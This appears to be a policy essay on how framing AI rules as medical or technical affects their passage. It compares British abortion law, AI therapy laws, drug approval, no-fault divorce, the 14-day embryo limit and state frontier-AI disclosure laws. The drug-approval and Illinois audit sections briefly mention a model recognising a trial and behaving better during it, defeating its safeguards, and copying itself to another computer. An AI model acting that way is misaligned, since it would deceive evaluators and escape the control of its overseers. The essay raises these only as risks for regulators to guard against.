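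Left-right ideology did not affect how strongly respondents favoured safety. That is encouraging for anyone who wants support from both parties, but legislators may differ from the public. Respondents with high incomes, advanced education and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than others, and most legislators probably resemble that group.

The experiment also doesn't show which kind of safety people had in mind. An advocate could cite the 12-point gap to support presenting a rule as a product test, a security review or a guard against loss of control. To choose among these descriptions, researchers would have to keep the rule the same and change only the reason given for it.

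In March 2026, a preregistered trial by Social Change Lab, a non-profit that researches social movements and public opinion, measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act on different harms from AI. The essay *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites the trial in questioning whether warnings of catastrophe move people outside the AI safety community. However, people who say they are willing to act may not do so, and Amsalem and Zoizner found that frames affect behaviour much less than they affect attitudes. The harm that most alarms British adults may also not be the easiest for a legislature to regulate.

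*Engagious' AI message testing August 2026 (2026)* describes two rounds of focus groups in which a consultancy tested whole scripts, with participants using dials to register their reactions as they listened. The first script focused on the people who run the AI companies, naming Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The full extent of the Hugging Face incident came to light before the second round, and the consultancy replaced the references to the three men with a simple account of the incident. It reports a sizeable persuasive effect. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

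The consultants removed one argument while adding another, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from mentioning the incident. Focus groups are also small, and nothing indicates that participants were randomly assigned to scripts. Still, the second script gave people a new fact rather than a new description of a familiar danger. If the improvement was real, learning about an actual failure may have persuaded people in a way that a change of label could not.

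SafeToSay, a messaging guide for advocates, calls an analogy with safety standards the "single most effective bridge to conservative audiences". It recommends contrasting those standards with the $175 million that it says the AI industry spent on political committees. That message combines a product-testing frame with an attack on the industry's political spending, so a successful test of it would not show which part worked. The guide also says that 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats already agree that testing standards are needed. If so, few voters still need persuading of the general idea, and the harder task is to win support for letting the government stop a release.

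### What members of parliament say about AI

Legislators' speeches give a better idea of which frames they are willing to use. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. They used a language model to find the speeches about AI and work and to classify the responses speakers proposed.

| Response | Examples | Share of mentions |
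|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | Infrastructure, support for firms | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | Limits on surveillance, moratoria | 21.8% |
| Training | Reskilling, AI literacy | 20.6% |
| Compensation | Unemployment insurance, basic income | 2.3% |

Speakers mentioned ways of promoting AI about two and a half times as often as ways of restricting it. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the public's preference for safety, because the two studies covered different questions. A member who wants her country to invest in AI at work may also want strict tests for the most powerful models. Speeches about AI and work were also rare, making up less than 1% of the total even in 2026.

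Parties that saw AI as a threat did not always favour restricting it. Social democrats described AI as a threat and as an opportunity about equally often, yet leaned towards helping people and firms adopt it. Greens were somewhat more likely to see a threat, but split evenly between regulation and investment. Only the radical left made restriction its main response. The radical right sided with the mainstream right in promoting AI, even though earlier research had linked support for radical-right parties to the risk of losing work to automation. An advocate who convinces a legislator that AI is dangerous may therefore still have to argue separately for a restriction.

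Parties in government were more likely than those in opposition to call AI an opportunity and to favour investment, even after the researchers controlled for party family, country and year. If holding office causes some of that difference, a party that adopts a safety frame in opposition may use it less once it governs. The researchers could not test whether office has this effect, because they observed the frames politicians chose in speeches and did not assign them.

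### From a frame to a vote

None of the studies cited here measured whether a frame changed a roll-call vote. The closest is *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information* (Zelizer 2018), a field experiment that gave randomly selected state legislators policy research on pending proposals. It tested the effect of information rather than comparing two groups given different reasons to support the same bill.

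Researchers could adapt that design by sending half of a chamber's members a summary that presents an AI bill as a product-testing requirement, sending the other half a summary that presents it as a safeguard against losing control of AI, and comparing the votes. But members talk to one another, so both groups would soon hear both descriptions, along with the opponents' version. Party leaders might also settle the outcome before anyone read the summaries.

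A single chamber also has too few members to measure a frame's effect precisely. If 100 legislators were divided equally between the two summaries of a bill that about half of them support, chance alone could easily produce a gap in support of nearly 20 percentage points between the groups. A frame that changed three votes would be almost impossible to detect, though three votes can decide whether a bill passes. Researchers could combine results from many bills and chambers, but they would have to assume that a frame works much the same way on a bill about insurance pricing as on one about frontier models.

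Even a much larger experiment of this kind would miss some effects of framing, because it would show everyone the same bill text. By the final vote on Idaho's bail software bill, for example, both the text and the reason to support it had changed.

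## The medical frame: abortion law in Britain and AI in health care

Experiments on framing usually keep a rule the same and change only the reason given for it. In Britain in 1966 and 1967, both the text of a disputed abortion bill and the reason given for it changed as doctors' organisations bargained with its sponsor for more than a year. The bill became the Abortion Act 1967, which still governs abortion services in England, Wales and Scotland.

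Lawmakers who adopt a medical frame treat a disputed act as something that happens between a practitioner and a patient. They can leave hard cases to a profession that the public trusts. A licensing system already exists, with registers and disciplinary bodies, so no new enforcer is needed. Whether to allow something depends on the harm to patients, on which doctors can give evidence. Members who would rather not say whether the act is right or wrong can vote on who is competent to perform it.

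### From a social bill to a medical one

An act of 1861 made it a crime in England and Wales to procure a miscarriage. In 1938 a jury acquitted the gynaecologist Aleck Bourne, who had ended the pregnancy of a 14-year-old raped by soldiers. The judge had told the jury that a doctor could lawfully operate to stop a woman becoming "a physical or mental wreck". Doctors gradually interpreted that phrase more broadly. According to Gleeson (2007), in *Persuading Parliament*, National Health Service (NHS) hospitals carried out about 2,300 abortions in 1961 and 9,700 in 1967. But some doctors still feared that another jury might take a narrower view.

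The Abortion Law Reform Association had campaigned since 1936, mainly on behalf of married women with too many children or too little money. Seven attempts to reform the law failed before one succeeded. The association revived after thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects in around 349 British babies before its withdrawal in 1961. Its new leaders sought doctors' support, surveyed 750 of them in London and gave the results to newspapers.

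In June 1966 the Liberal MP David Steel introduced the Medical Termination of Pregnancy Bill. Its title and purpose were medical, since it dealt with abortion by "a registered medical practitioner", but some of its grounds for abortion were not. One clause covered a woman whose capacity as a mother would be "severely overstrained", and another covered rape and pregnancy in girls under 16.

The British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists objected that these clauses named "indications which are not medical". They were also defending their authority. *‘A disastrous blow’* (Crook, 2019) describes gynaecologists' worry that a list of grounds in the law would give patients a claim to treatment. The college warned Steel that its members would not apply the social clause, and he dropped it. He also dropped the rape clause, on the BMA's advice.

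Social reasons then returned as part of the definition of health. The two medical bodies had suggested that a doctor might consider a patient's "total environment". Dugald Baird, a professor in Aberdeen who had offered abortions for years under Scotland's more flexible law, urged Steel not to separate social from medical factors. Davis and Davidson (2006), in *“A Fifth Freedom” or “Hideous Atheistic Expediency”?*, credit Baird with decisively influencing the amendments Steel made that December.

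The final Act allowed a doctor to end a pregnancy if two doctors believed in good faith that continuing it would pose a greater risk than ending it to the physical or mental health of the woman or her existing children. They could take account of her "actual or reasonably foreseeable environment". They could also approve an abortion to save her life, or if there was a substantial risk that the child would be seriously handicapped.

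Steel found the handicap ground "ethically the most difficult" part of the bill, and he used medical authority to defend it. He told the Commons that the BMA had recommended exactly this kind of provision. He later wrote that the Church of England could hardly oppose a clause that the doctors' own organisations had approved. But the Archbishop of Canterbury called the clause "very unsatisfactory", and a bishop tried to rewrite it around the woman's own capacity to cope. The Lords defeated him by 75 votes to 32. The doctors' endorsement gave hesitant members a reason to vote yes, but the moral argument continued, in one sitting for thirteen and a half hours.

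It is hard to say how much the medical changes to the text mattered, because the Commons had already approved the bill's general principle at second reading, by 223 to 29 in July 1966, when the social clauses were still in it. Opposition grew later, so Steel may have needed the doctors' support by the end, and he certainly needed doctors to carry out the operations. But thalidomide had already changed many minds and the Labour government found time for the debates, both of which would have helped the bill even under a different title.

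### What doctors did with their new power

The number of legal abortions in England and Wales reached 167,149 in 1973, according to Sheldon, Davis and colleagues (2018) in *The Abortion Act (1967)*. More than 50,000 of these were for women who had come from countries with stricter laws. The gynaecologists' college had expected practice to become only slightly more liberal.

Parliament had removed a ground for overburdened mothers, but psychiatrists approved abortions for such women by certifying that they were at risk of breakdown. Crook reports 28,849 abortions in the Act's first ten months, of which 20,746, or 72%, were for a risk to the woman's physical or mental health. By 1970 three-quarters of legal abortions were on psychiatric grounds. One physician observed in *The Lancet* that these psychiatric problems were usually reactions to the situation an unwanted pregnancy had created.

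A woman's access to abortion depended on which doctor she saw. In 1970 about 10% of consultant gynaecologists allowed abortion freely, 6% refused it in all circumstances, and the rest used their judgement. The NHS paid for 99% of abortions in Newcastle and just over 20% in Birmingham. Charities opened where the NHS did little and turned almost nobody away.

Courts let medical practice settle what the Act meant. By 1981 nurses were carrying out most steps in drug-induced abortions, although the Act required a doctor to terminate the pregnancy. The House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld the practice by three votes to two, partly because the judges did not want to disrupt safe treatment. The paperwork became routine. Inspectors reported in 2016 that doctors at one charity were signing approval forms in piles of 30 to 60. When an undercover *Daily Mail* reporter told the same charity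 "I just don't want the baby", staff recorded that she was "unable emotionally to continue with pregnancy".

Reformers therefore got much of what they wanted through doctors' discretion, but women did not get a right to an abortion. A woman whom doctors refused could only look for other doctors. The legal scholar Sally Sheldon, whom Davis and Davidson quote, called medicalisation both the law's "greatest strength" and "its greatest weakness", because it defused the political conflict but left women dependent on doctors' good will.

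The medical frame is only partly to blame for that loss, because the reform association did not ask for abortion on request, and in 1971 Steel said he did not foresee a law that allowed it. Gleeson describes a clearer loss. The association had brought medical authority into the debate to make its case respectable, then found that the BMA could use that authority against the clauses the association had campaigned for since the 1930s.

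### The crime that stayed on the books

The 1967 Act kept the old offences but made an exception for abortions under medical control. Keeping the offences made little difference to women while an abortion meant an operation that somebody else had to perform. It mattered more once a woman could end a pregnancy with pills. *The British 1967 Abortion Act*, an article written before the recent reform, pointed out that a woman who did this without two doctors' permission could receive a life sentence.

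Nicola Packer took abortion pills at home during a coronavirus lockdown in 2020. She was about 26 weeks pregnant, past the 10-week limit for home use, and told the court she had not known how far along she was. Police arrested her in hospital, and a jury acquitted her in 2025, as Fox (2026) recounts in *Automatic pardons ‘will be huge relief’ for women convicted over abortions*.

The Labour MP Tonia Antoniazzi opened with Packer's case on 17 June 2025, when she asked the Commons to stop the prosecution of women for ending their own pregnancies. She too chose a narrow frame, presenting her amendment to a crime and policing bill as help for vulnerable women. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records her reassuring members that the 24-week limit and the two doctors' signatures would remain. When an opponent raised the interests of the unborn child, she replied that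 she did not see this as a discussion about the Abortion Act, "because this is the Crime and Policing Bill".

Members also had a broader proposal before them from Stella Creasy, another Labour MP, who wanted to repeal the offences altogether and tie the law to international agreements on women's rights. Antoniazzi opposed it partly because abortion providers feared for the services that the 1967 settlement protected. By then, the settlement's defenders included people who wanted further reform.

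Some members disliked the narrow route. The Conservative Simon Hoare said that Parliament kept attaching abortion measures to other bills, and he wanted a separate bill with evidence from all sides. Mary Neal, in *The abortion decriminalisation amendments at Westminster* (2025), likewise argued that amending a government bill was the wrong way to change this law. Toby Perkins, a Labour member who agreed that the law needed reform, objected that a measure described as narrow would rule out prosecution whatever the facts of the case.

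The Commons approved the amendment by 379 to 137. James (2025) reported in *Legislation to decriminalise abortion for women clears the Commons* that it was a free vote and the government was neutral. The BMA supported the change in *MPs back decriminalisation of abortion*. In March 2026 the Lords rejected an attempt to remove the amendment by 185 to 148, according to *Decriminalisation of abortion* (2026), a briefing from SPUC, which opposes abortion. The law took effect on 29 April 2026, and automatic pardons for women followed on 16 November.

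Doctors who act outside the 1967 Act can still face prosecution, as can anyone else who helps a woman act outside it. IBTimes UK's *UK Automatically Pardons Women Prosecuted for Abortions* (2026) notes that the Act still governs access to services. Parliament took 58 years to remove the threat of prosecution from women, and doctors still have the power it gave them in 1967.

### How far the case carries over to a restriction

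The Abortion Act loosened a prohibition, while an AI safety rule would usually create one. Doctors had a reason to negotiate over Steel's bill, because if it had failed, the ban and their legal worries would have remained. Developers keep the freedom they already have if an AI bill fails, so they can wait, and describing the bill in medical terms gives them no reason to stop waiting.

Discretion would also have a different effect on AI rules. Doctors who applied the 1967 Abortion Act generously made abortions easier to obtain, which suited most reformers, whereas lenient certifiers of AI models would weaken a restriction that reformers had asked for. The British case is poor evidence that medical language makes a restriction easier to pass, although such language can support restrictions, as when American states justified new rules for abortion clinics as protecting women's health.

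British abortion law is better evidence about what happens after a legislature accepts a medical frame. A legislature that asks a profession to certify something also gives it much of the power to decide what the rule means. Members of the profession may disagree with each other, and their interests may differ from those of the advocates who brought them in. This is true whether the certificate permits an abortion or the release of a model.

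### Therapy laws and false credentials

Legislatures have already used the medical frame to restrict AI where a chatbot does something that normally requires a licence. In 2025 Illinois and Nevada restricted AI therapy, Utah regulated mental health chatbots, and California passed a law against AI systems that pass themselves off as licensed health professionals.

Illinois went furthest with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which allows only licensed professionals to provide or advertise therapy. They may use AI for administrative work, but may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions by itself. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires their suppliers to tell users they are talking to a machine.

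| Law | What it forbids | Who enforces it | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois HB 1806 | Therapy by AI without a licensed professional; therapeutic conversations between AI and a therapist's clients | The state's professional licensing department, with fines of up to $10,000 | Peer support, religious counselling, and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy |
| Nevada AB 406 | Offering AI that practises mental health care, or claiming that it can | State health officials, with fines of up to $15,000 | Self-help products that do not claim to give professional care; administrative tools |
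| Utah HB 452 | Hiding that a mental health chatbot is AI; selling users' health information, with some exceptions | The state's consumer protection division, with fines of up to $2,500 | Chatbots that a reasonable person would not expect to provide therapy |
| California AB 489 | AI whose design or advertising implies that a licensed person is giving the care | The boards that license health professions | Medical advice from a chatbot that does not suggest it has a licence |

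All four laws depend heavily on the role a system appears to play. This is natural in licensing law, which has long distinguished a friend who listens from a stranger who advertises as a psychologist, but it works less well for general-purpose chatbots. Someone in distress can have much the same conversation with an assistant sold for homework and email as with one sold for therapy, yet the rule may not cover the homework assistant. A company could sometimes comply by rewriting its advertisements without changing the model.

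Nevada's law might apply more broadly, because it also covers AI programmed to provide a service that would count as professional care if a person provided it. A regulator could argue that a general chatbot does this whenever it counsels a user through depression. The company would reply that it had programmed the system to answer all kinds of questions. The law's reach is uncertain until an agency or a court settles the point.

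These laws work well for supporters who want to stop companies from selling fake therapists. They work less well for preventing a chatbot from encouraging a suicidal person, since it can do that without claiming to have a licence. Laws on companion chatbots for minors address that danger through child protection instead.

Professional interest probably helps such bills pass. The Illinois branch of the National Association of Social Workers supported the state's ban, which protects clients from bad advice and therapists from a cheap competitor. Doctors had a similar interest in the 1967 Act, which strengthened their control over a service that unlicensed women had also provided. Professional groups can speak from experience with patients, but they have less reason to care about dangers outside their own field. None of these four laws limits how powerful a model a developer may build.

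### Drug-style approval for frontier models

A drug regulator comes closer to what many advocates of frontier AI rules want. In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until it has shown the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective for a stated use and the FDA has approved it. The thalidomide scandal helped to shape this system too, by leading Congress to strengthen the drug laws in 1962.

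In 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked the Senate for a similar review before companies release AI systems widely, and Hatheway reasons similarly in comparing AI developers with drug makers. Of the bills before Congress in December 2026, Schiff's MONITOR Act most resembles drug approval, since it would require approval before each release. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill borrows less from drug law, because it would require developers to take part in tests but not to prove that their models are safe. It would not cover models below its computing threshold, however they behaved.

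Drug trials work because each one tests a narrow question. Researchers give a fixed product to a defined group of patients and measure an outcome they chose in advance. A general-purpose model has no single use or defined group of patients, so a regulator would have to decide which uses to test. The regulator could set workable thresholds for particular dangers, such as help with making a biological weapon, but these would miss any danger nobody had thought to test for.

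Rare failures are a harder problem. If 3,000 people take a drug and none of them has a certain reaction, researchers can be about 95% confident that it affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. That is useful for a drug because it harms patients one at a time, so doctors can report rarer reactions after it goes on sale and the regulator can withdraw it. The same result is much less reassuring about a loss of control over AI, which might be disastrous even if it happened only once. Some people also fear that an AI model might recognise a trial and behave better during it, which a drug cannot do.

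These objections count against copying the FDA's methods more than against requiring approval. A regulator could refuse to approve a model until its developer had shown that the safeguards would hold even if the model tried to defeat them. The regulator would take its standard of proof from security engineering, and only its power to withhold approval from medicine. Supporters of the medical comparison may value that part of it most, since it reminds lawmakers that they already let an agency keep unproven products off the market.

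In Britain, women whom NHS doctors refused an abortion could turn to charities that refused hardly anyone. A bill that relies on outside verifiers might likewise let an AI developer that fails with one verifier go to another. If AI companies can choose and pay their verifiers, the lenient ones will attract business, and their practice may come to define what "safe" means. A drafter could reduce that risk by having the government assign the verifier and requiring developers to disclose every earlier refusal.

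A bill that borrowed only the familiar final approval from drug law, and applied it before a model's release, would also miss harm from a model that its developer is still testing or uses only internally. Drug law partly addresses this problem, because a company generally needs the FDA's clearance before it first gives an experimental drug to people. The equivalent for AI would be permission to train a model, or to run it with access to the internet. Developers would probably resist that requirement more strongly than a check before release.

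## The technical frame: divorce law, embryo research and frontier AI disclosure

Under a medical frame, legislators leave much of a disputed decision to doctors. They can similarly treat other disputes as technical and rely on lawyers, scientists or engineers. A legislator who would rather not argue about the meaning of marriage or the status of an embryo can then vote on whether the experts have drafted a workable rule.

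Technical framing takes two main forms. In an **expert repair**, reformers present a change as a correction to existing law, usually because the law no longer matches what people do. With a **measurable line**, legislators who disagree about a moral question settle on a number that anybody can check, such as a count of days. American states rewrote their divorce laws as an expert repair, and Britain regulated embryo research with a measurable line. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois use both.

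People who already control a policy area have their own reason to call it technical. The kind of policy monopoly Baumgartner and Jones described lasts longer if outsiders think the subject is dull or too hard to understand.

### No-fault divorce as an expert repair

Until the late 1960s, most American states granted a divorce only to a spouse who could prove that the other had committed a recognised wrong, such as adultery, desertion or cruelty. Leeson and Pierson (2015), in *Economic origins of the no-fault divorce revolution*, describe how couples got round these laws from about 1870. Spouses who both wanted to part made up evidence, and lawyers and judges often went along with it. Couples with money could use Nevada's easier law after one of them had spent six weeks there.

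New York legislators loosened the state's divorce law in 1966 by letting couples turn a separation agreement into a divorce after two years. California went further in 1969 with the Family Law Act, which let a spouse cite irreconcilable differences without accusing anybody. By 1985 every state allowed some form of no-fault divorce.

In *Silent Revolution* (1988), Northwestern University political scientist Herbert Jacob asked how a change as large as no-fault divorce had come about with so little public argument. His answer was "routine policy-making". Legislators usually fight over major social questions in public, but they pass a steady flow of other measures that they regard as ordinary business. According to a synopsis on the bookseller Powell's website, they took no-fault divorce for a technical correction. Fraudulent petitions had become an embarrassment, and legal reformers said they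 wanted only to make the statutes match current practice.

Jacob's explanation depends on conditions that many disputed bills don't meet. Lawyers already agreed that the old law had a defect, and the proposed remedy resembled what courts were doing anyway. A small group of specialists could draft it without a public campaign. Nobody had yet drawn much attention to the people who might lose by it, including divorced women and their children. According to the synopsis, that subject later became controversial, so legislators were unlikely to treat it as routine again. If so, no-fault divorce passed quietly partly because legislators didn't know what it would do.

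Even among lawyers, a bill presented as a repair sometimes also needed a sponsor whom other experts recognised. In 1952 the National Association of Women Lawyers approved a model divorce bill, which it described as mostly a restatement of the best existing law. The private commission that drafts uniform laws for the states refused to consider the bill unless a section of the American Bar Association submitted it.

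### Whether the reformers hid their purpose

Jacob sometimes wrote as though the reformers were concealing something. In *Reworking the Past, Imagining the Future*, a review of Jacob's book, Blumberg (1991) points out that Jacob called the procedural character of New York's proposal "an essential ruse" to avoid a debate about family life. Yet in his last chapter, Jacob acknowledged that he had no evidence of "conscious maneuver" and concluded that the reformers had taken advantage of opportunities intuitively.

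Blumberg, who taught family law, thought Jacob had mistaken sincere beliefs for tactics. Jacob saw the compulsory conciliation for couples in New York's 1966 divorce law as a concession to conservatives. But Howard Hilton Spellman, one of its main promoters, believed in the idea strongly enough to run the first conciliation bureau in Manhattan. The bureau failed, and Blumberg suspected that hindsight made its supporters look insincere.

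The California reform is a more useful warning for people who draft technical bills, because legislators accepted one part of an expert proposal and left out the part the experts considered most important. Herma Kay, a law professor involved in the reform, later wrote that the governor's commission gave its highest priority to a new unified family court, and wanted to remove fault from the law mainly to help that court do its work. The legislature adopted no-fault divorce without the court. Kay thought that judges who lacked the training the court would have provided then paid too little attention to the economic position of divorced women.

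### Fineman's reply

In *Neither Silent, nor Revolutionary* (1989), Martha Fineman, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, disputed both words of Jacob's title. She argued that no-fault divorce passed quietly because it was not a revolution. Lawyers and judges already let couples manipulate the old rules, so legislators had only changed the wording of the law to match that practice.

Fineman thought the larger changes came afterwards, when states rewrote the rules on property, alimony and child custody. These reforms caused open conflict, as fathers who felt they had lost ground to women campaigned for joint custody and professionals competed for a larger share of the divorce business. Fineman also noted that Wisconsin's experience did not fit the routine model, and that Jacob had admitted this without explaining why.

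Fineman shows that Jacob combined several reforms with different politics, but she probably understates how much no-fault divorce changed. Leeson and Pierson accept that couples who agreed to part could usually get a divorce under the old law. They add that faking adultery or moving to Nevada took time and money and sometimes damaged a spouse's reputation, and that many states went further than allowing divorce by mutual consent. In about two-thirds of states, one spouse can now end a marriage even if the other objects.

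According to Fineman, a husband who wanted to leave a blameless wife under the old law often needed her cooperation, so a wife with no income could bargain for a better settlement. Fineman writes that people recognised the need for new property rules only after no-fault divorce had removed that advantage. Leeson and Pierson cite one study that found smaller settlements for women in states that allowed divorce without consent. They also report that the divorce rate rose after states adopted such laws and then returned to its earlier level. If both findings are right, the laws had a more lasting effect on the terms of divorces than on their number.

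The reformers' description of no-fault divorce was accurate when both spouses wanted one but misleading when only one spouse did. Anyone who proposes an expert fix to a law could check for the same problem by asking whom the defect in the old law protected.

Jacob may also have given the routine process too much credit. Leeson and Pierson found that almost nobody had tested why states adopted no-fault. Economic changes or interest groups that stood to gain may have pushed legislators towards it. The reform was also not routine in New York in 2010, even though most of the country had lived with similar laws for a generation. Legislators there considered a bill that let one spouse swear that a marriage had broken down irretrievably at least six months earlier. The Assembly passed it easily, but VINnews reported a Senate vote of only 32 to 29.

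### Fourteen days

Reformers can present a rule as a repair only when the law has fallen behind an established practice. Legislators who had to regulate research on human embryos had no such practice to point to. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors combine egg and sperm in a laboratory, was born in 1978. Some people thought research on embryos was a form of killing, while others thought an early embryo was a cluster of cells with no claim to protection.

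In 1979 an ethics board advising the U.S. Department of Health, Education, and Welfare concluded that embryo research could be acceptable if scientists did not keep embryos alive beyond 14 days after fertilisation. By about that time an embryo in the womb has normally finished implanting. In 1984 a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the same limit for another reason. At around day 15 a band of cells called the **primitive streak** appears, marking where the body's head-to-tail axis will form. An embryo rarely splits into twins after that, so some people regard the streak as the beginning of an individual.

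The Warnock committee didn't think biology settled how long research on an embryo should be allowed. Its report acknowledged that development is continuous, with no single stage after which research becomes wrong. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had suggested a limit of 17 days, when the nervous system begins to form, and other bodies preferred the end of implantation. Three members of the committee opposed all research on embryos.

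Warnock argued for a fixed number of days because the law needs certainty. Scientists may disagree about whether an embryo has reached a given stage, and philosophers about whether the stage matters, but an inspector can count the days. Parliament adopted this approach in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, which forbids keeping an embryo after the primitive streak has appeared and treats the streak as having appeared by the end of 14 days, not counting time the embryo spent frozen.

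The 14-day limit did not end the political argument by itself. In February 1985, seven months after Warnock reported, MPs voted by 238 to 66 at second reading for Enoch Powell's bill to ban embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. When the Commons voted in 1990, members supported research within the limit by 364 to 193. By then scientists had organised a campaign, and a London team had just reported pregnancies from embryos that it had screened for inherited disease. In the United States, the ethics board had proposed the same limit, but it lost its funding in 1980, so no one could give the approval that federally funded IVF research required.

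Scientists could also easily accept the limit at first because, as the Stanford law professor Henry Greely has pointed out, nobody was yet able to keep a human embryo alive for that long. It gave opponents of the research a real prohibition without stopping any work that researchers could have done.

That changed in 2016, when teams in Cambridge and New York grew human embryos for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the 14-day rule. Some scientists and ethicists soon asked for a later limit. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed the 14-day limit from its list of absolute prohibitions and recommended case-by-case review where national law allowed it. Britain's fertility regulator proposed a 28-day limit in 2024. Supporters argue that organs begin to form between day 14 and day 28, and that scientists can hardly study this period in any other way because donated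 tissue from abortions mostly comes from later in pregnancy.

People accepted the 14-day limit for different reasons, so they may disagree about extending it to 28 days. Those who chose it because twinning has ended by then have no reason to move it, but those who saw it as a convenient stopping point may not object. They didn't have to confront this disagreement while nobody could keep embryos alive in the lab that long.

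Scientists have also found a way to study this stage without fertilising an egg. In 2023 a team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel used stem cells to grow structures that resemble a 14-day-old human embryo. A rule that counts from the mixing of egg and sperm does not clearly apply to these structures.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would mainly have regulated conduct. It would have required developers to be able to shut a covered model down, and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. An outside auditor would have checked their compliance every year. According to PYMNTS, developers would also have had to file a safety plan with the attorney general, and could have faced liability for actual harm or an imminent threat to the public.

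After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, then amended SB 53 to carry out the report's recommendations. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described SB 53 as "much narrower" than the earlier bill. Legislators could now say they were following the advice of experts the governor had chosen.

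SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* puts the law's threshold for such a risk at serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. Before releasing or modifying a frontier model, developers must also publish a report on its capabilities, its intended uses and the results of their risk assessments, according to Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law*. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who raise concerns from retaliation.

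New York legislators made a similar retreat within a single bill. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the version of the RAISE Act they first passed would have barred some releases. The governor signed an amended version that Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) describes as closely aligned with SB 53. Illinois legislators then used the California and New York laws as their model.

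| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended 2026) | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in cost | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Who has the most duties | Any developer of a covered model | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
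| Disclosure | Safety plan, with a redacted public copy | Public safety framework; report on each new model | Public safety framework; report on each new model | Public safety framework; report on each new model |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Every year | None | None | Every year, from 2028 |
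| Bar on dangerous releases | Yes | No | No | No |
| Liability | Attorney general could sue over harm or imminent danger; penalties tied to training cost | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Between SB 1047 and SB 53, California legislators dropped the ban on dangerous releases, the shutdown requirement, the yearly audit and the penalties tied to the cost of training. They also made the deadline for reporting most incidents five times as long. The maximum fine under SB 53 is small for a company whose revenue exceeds $500 million.

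All three laws still cover the feared danger, a model that escapes its developer's control, as well as help with weapons and autonomous attacks. A developer must explain how it would deal with a loss of control, but nobody has to approve the explanation before the model goes on sale. In this case the technical frame left the definition of the problem broad and weakened the remedy. Gottheimer and Lawler's security bill has a strong remedy but covers a narrower set of dangers.

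### What Illinois added

DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the three state laws very similar, with one prominent exception. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor to check their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), which restores part of what California had dropped. Nobody can yet say how well the audits and safety frameworks work, because they only become compulsory in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

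*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that the auditors will judge each company against its own standards. If a developer promises to test every new model for the ability to copy itself to another computer, for example, an auditor can check whether it ran the tests. But if the developer never made that promise, its failure to test may not count against it.

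This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because an auditor can more easily catch them breaking a precise promise. Publishing the frameworks partly counters this, since journalists, customers and rival firms can compare them and ask why one company promises less than another. A legislature could remove the problem by setting minimum standards, but it would then be asking companies to do more than keep their promises, and the bill would be harder to present as a repair.

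Audits should still make disclosure more reliable. Under the California law, outsiders mostly have to take a company's word for what happens inside it, unless an employee comes forward or the attorney general investigates. In Illinois, an independent auditor will have checked, though auditors, like other verifiers whom developers choose and pay, may be lenient.

### Computing power as a measurable line

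None of these laws applies to every AI model, and drafters needed a way to say which ones are powerful enough to matter. They chose the amount of computation used in training. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* compares it to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. Developers can estimate it in advance with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

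Tokens are the pieces of text from which a model learns. For each token, each weight is used in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program corrects it. Training a model with 1 trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or 1.02 × 10²⁶, operations, which is just over the 10²⁶ threshold in all three states. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold one-tenth as high, at 10²⁵.

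The number is useful for much the same reason as Warnock's 14 days. People can count operations even though they cannot agree on how to measure a model's danger. A developer knows before training starts whether the law will apply, and a small company can see that it won't. That helps politically, because a sponsor can tell start-ups that the bill won't cover them. But Engine, which represents start-ups, argues that a standard built for the largest models still affects the smaller firms that build products on those models.

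Embryos develop at the same pace as they did in 1984, so a 14-day limit still marks the same stage of growth. But 10²⁶ operations do not always produce the same kind of model, because developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations today could be matched in two years by one that takes 1.1 × 10²⁵. The state laws would cover the first model but not the second, which would use about a ninth of the threshold amount.

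Developers can also improve performance without much extra training by training a small model on a large one's answers, or by letting a finished model spend longer on each question. As computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford to exceed a fixed threshold, including some whose models are no longer unusual. The threshold can therefore exclude some capable models while covering ordinary ones.

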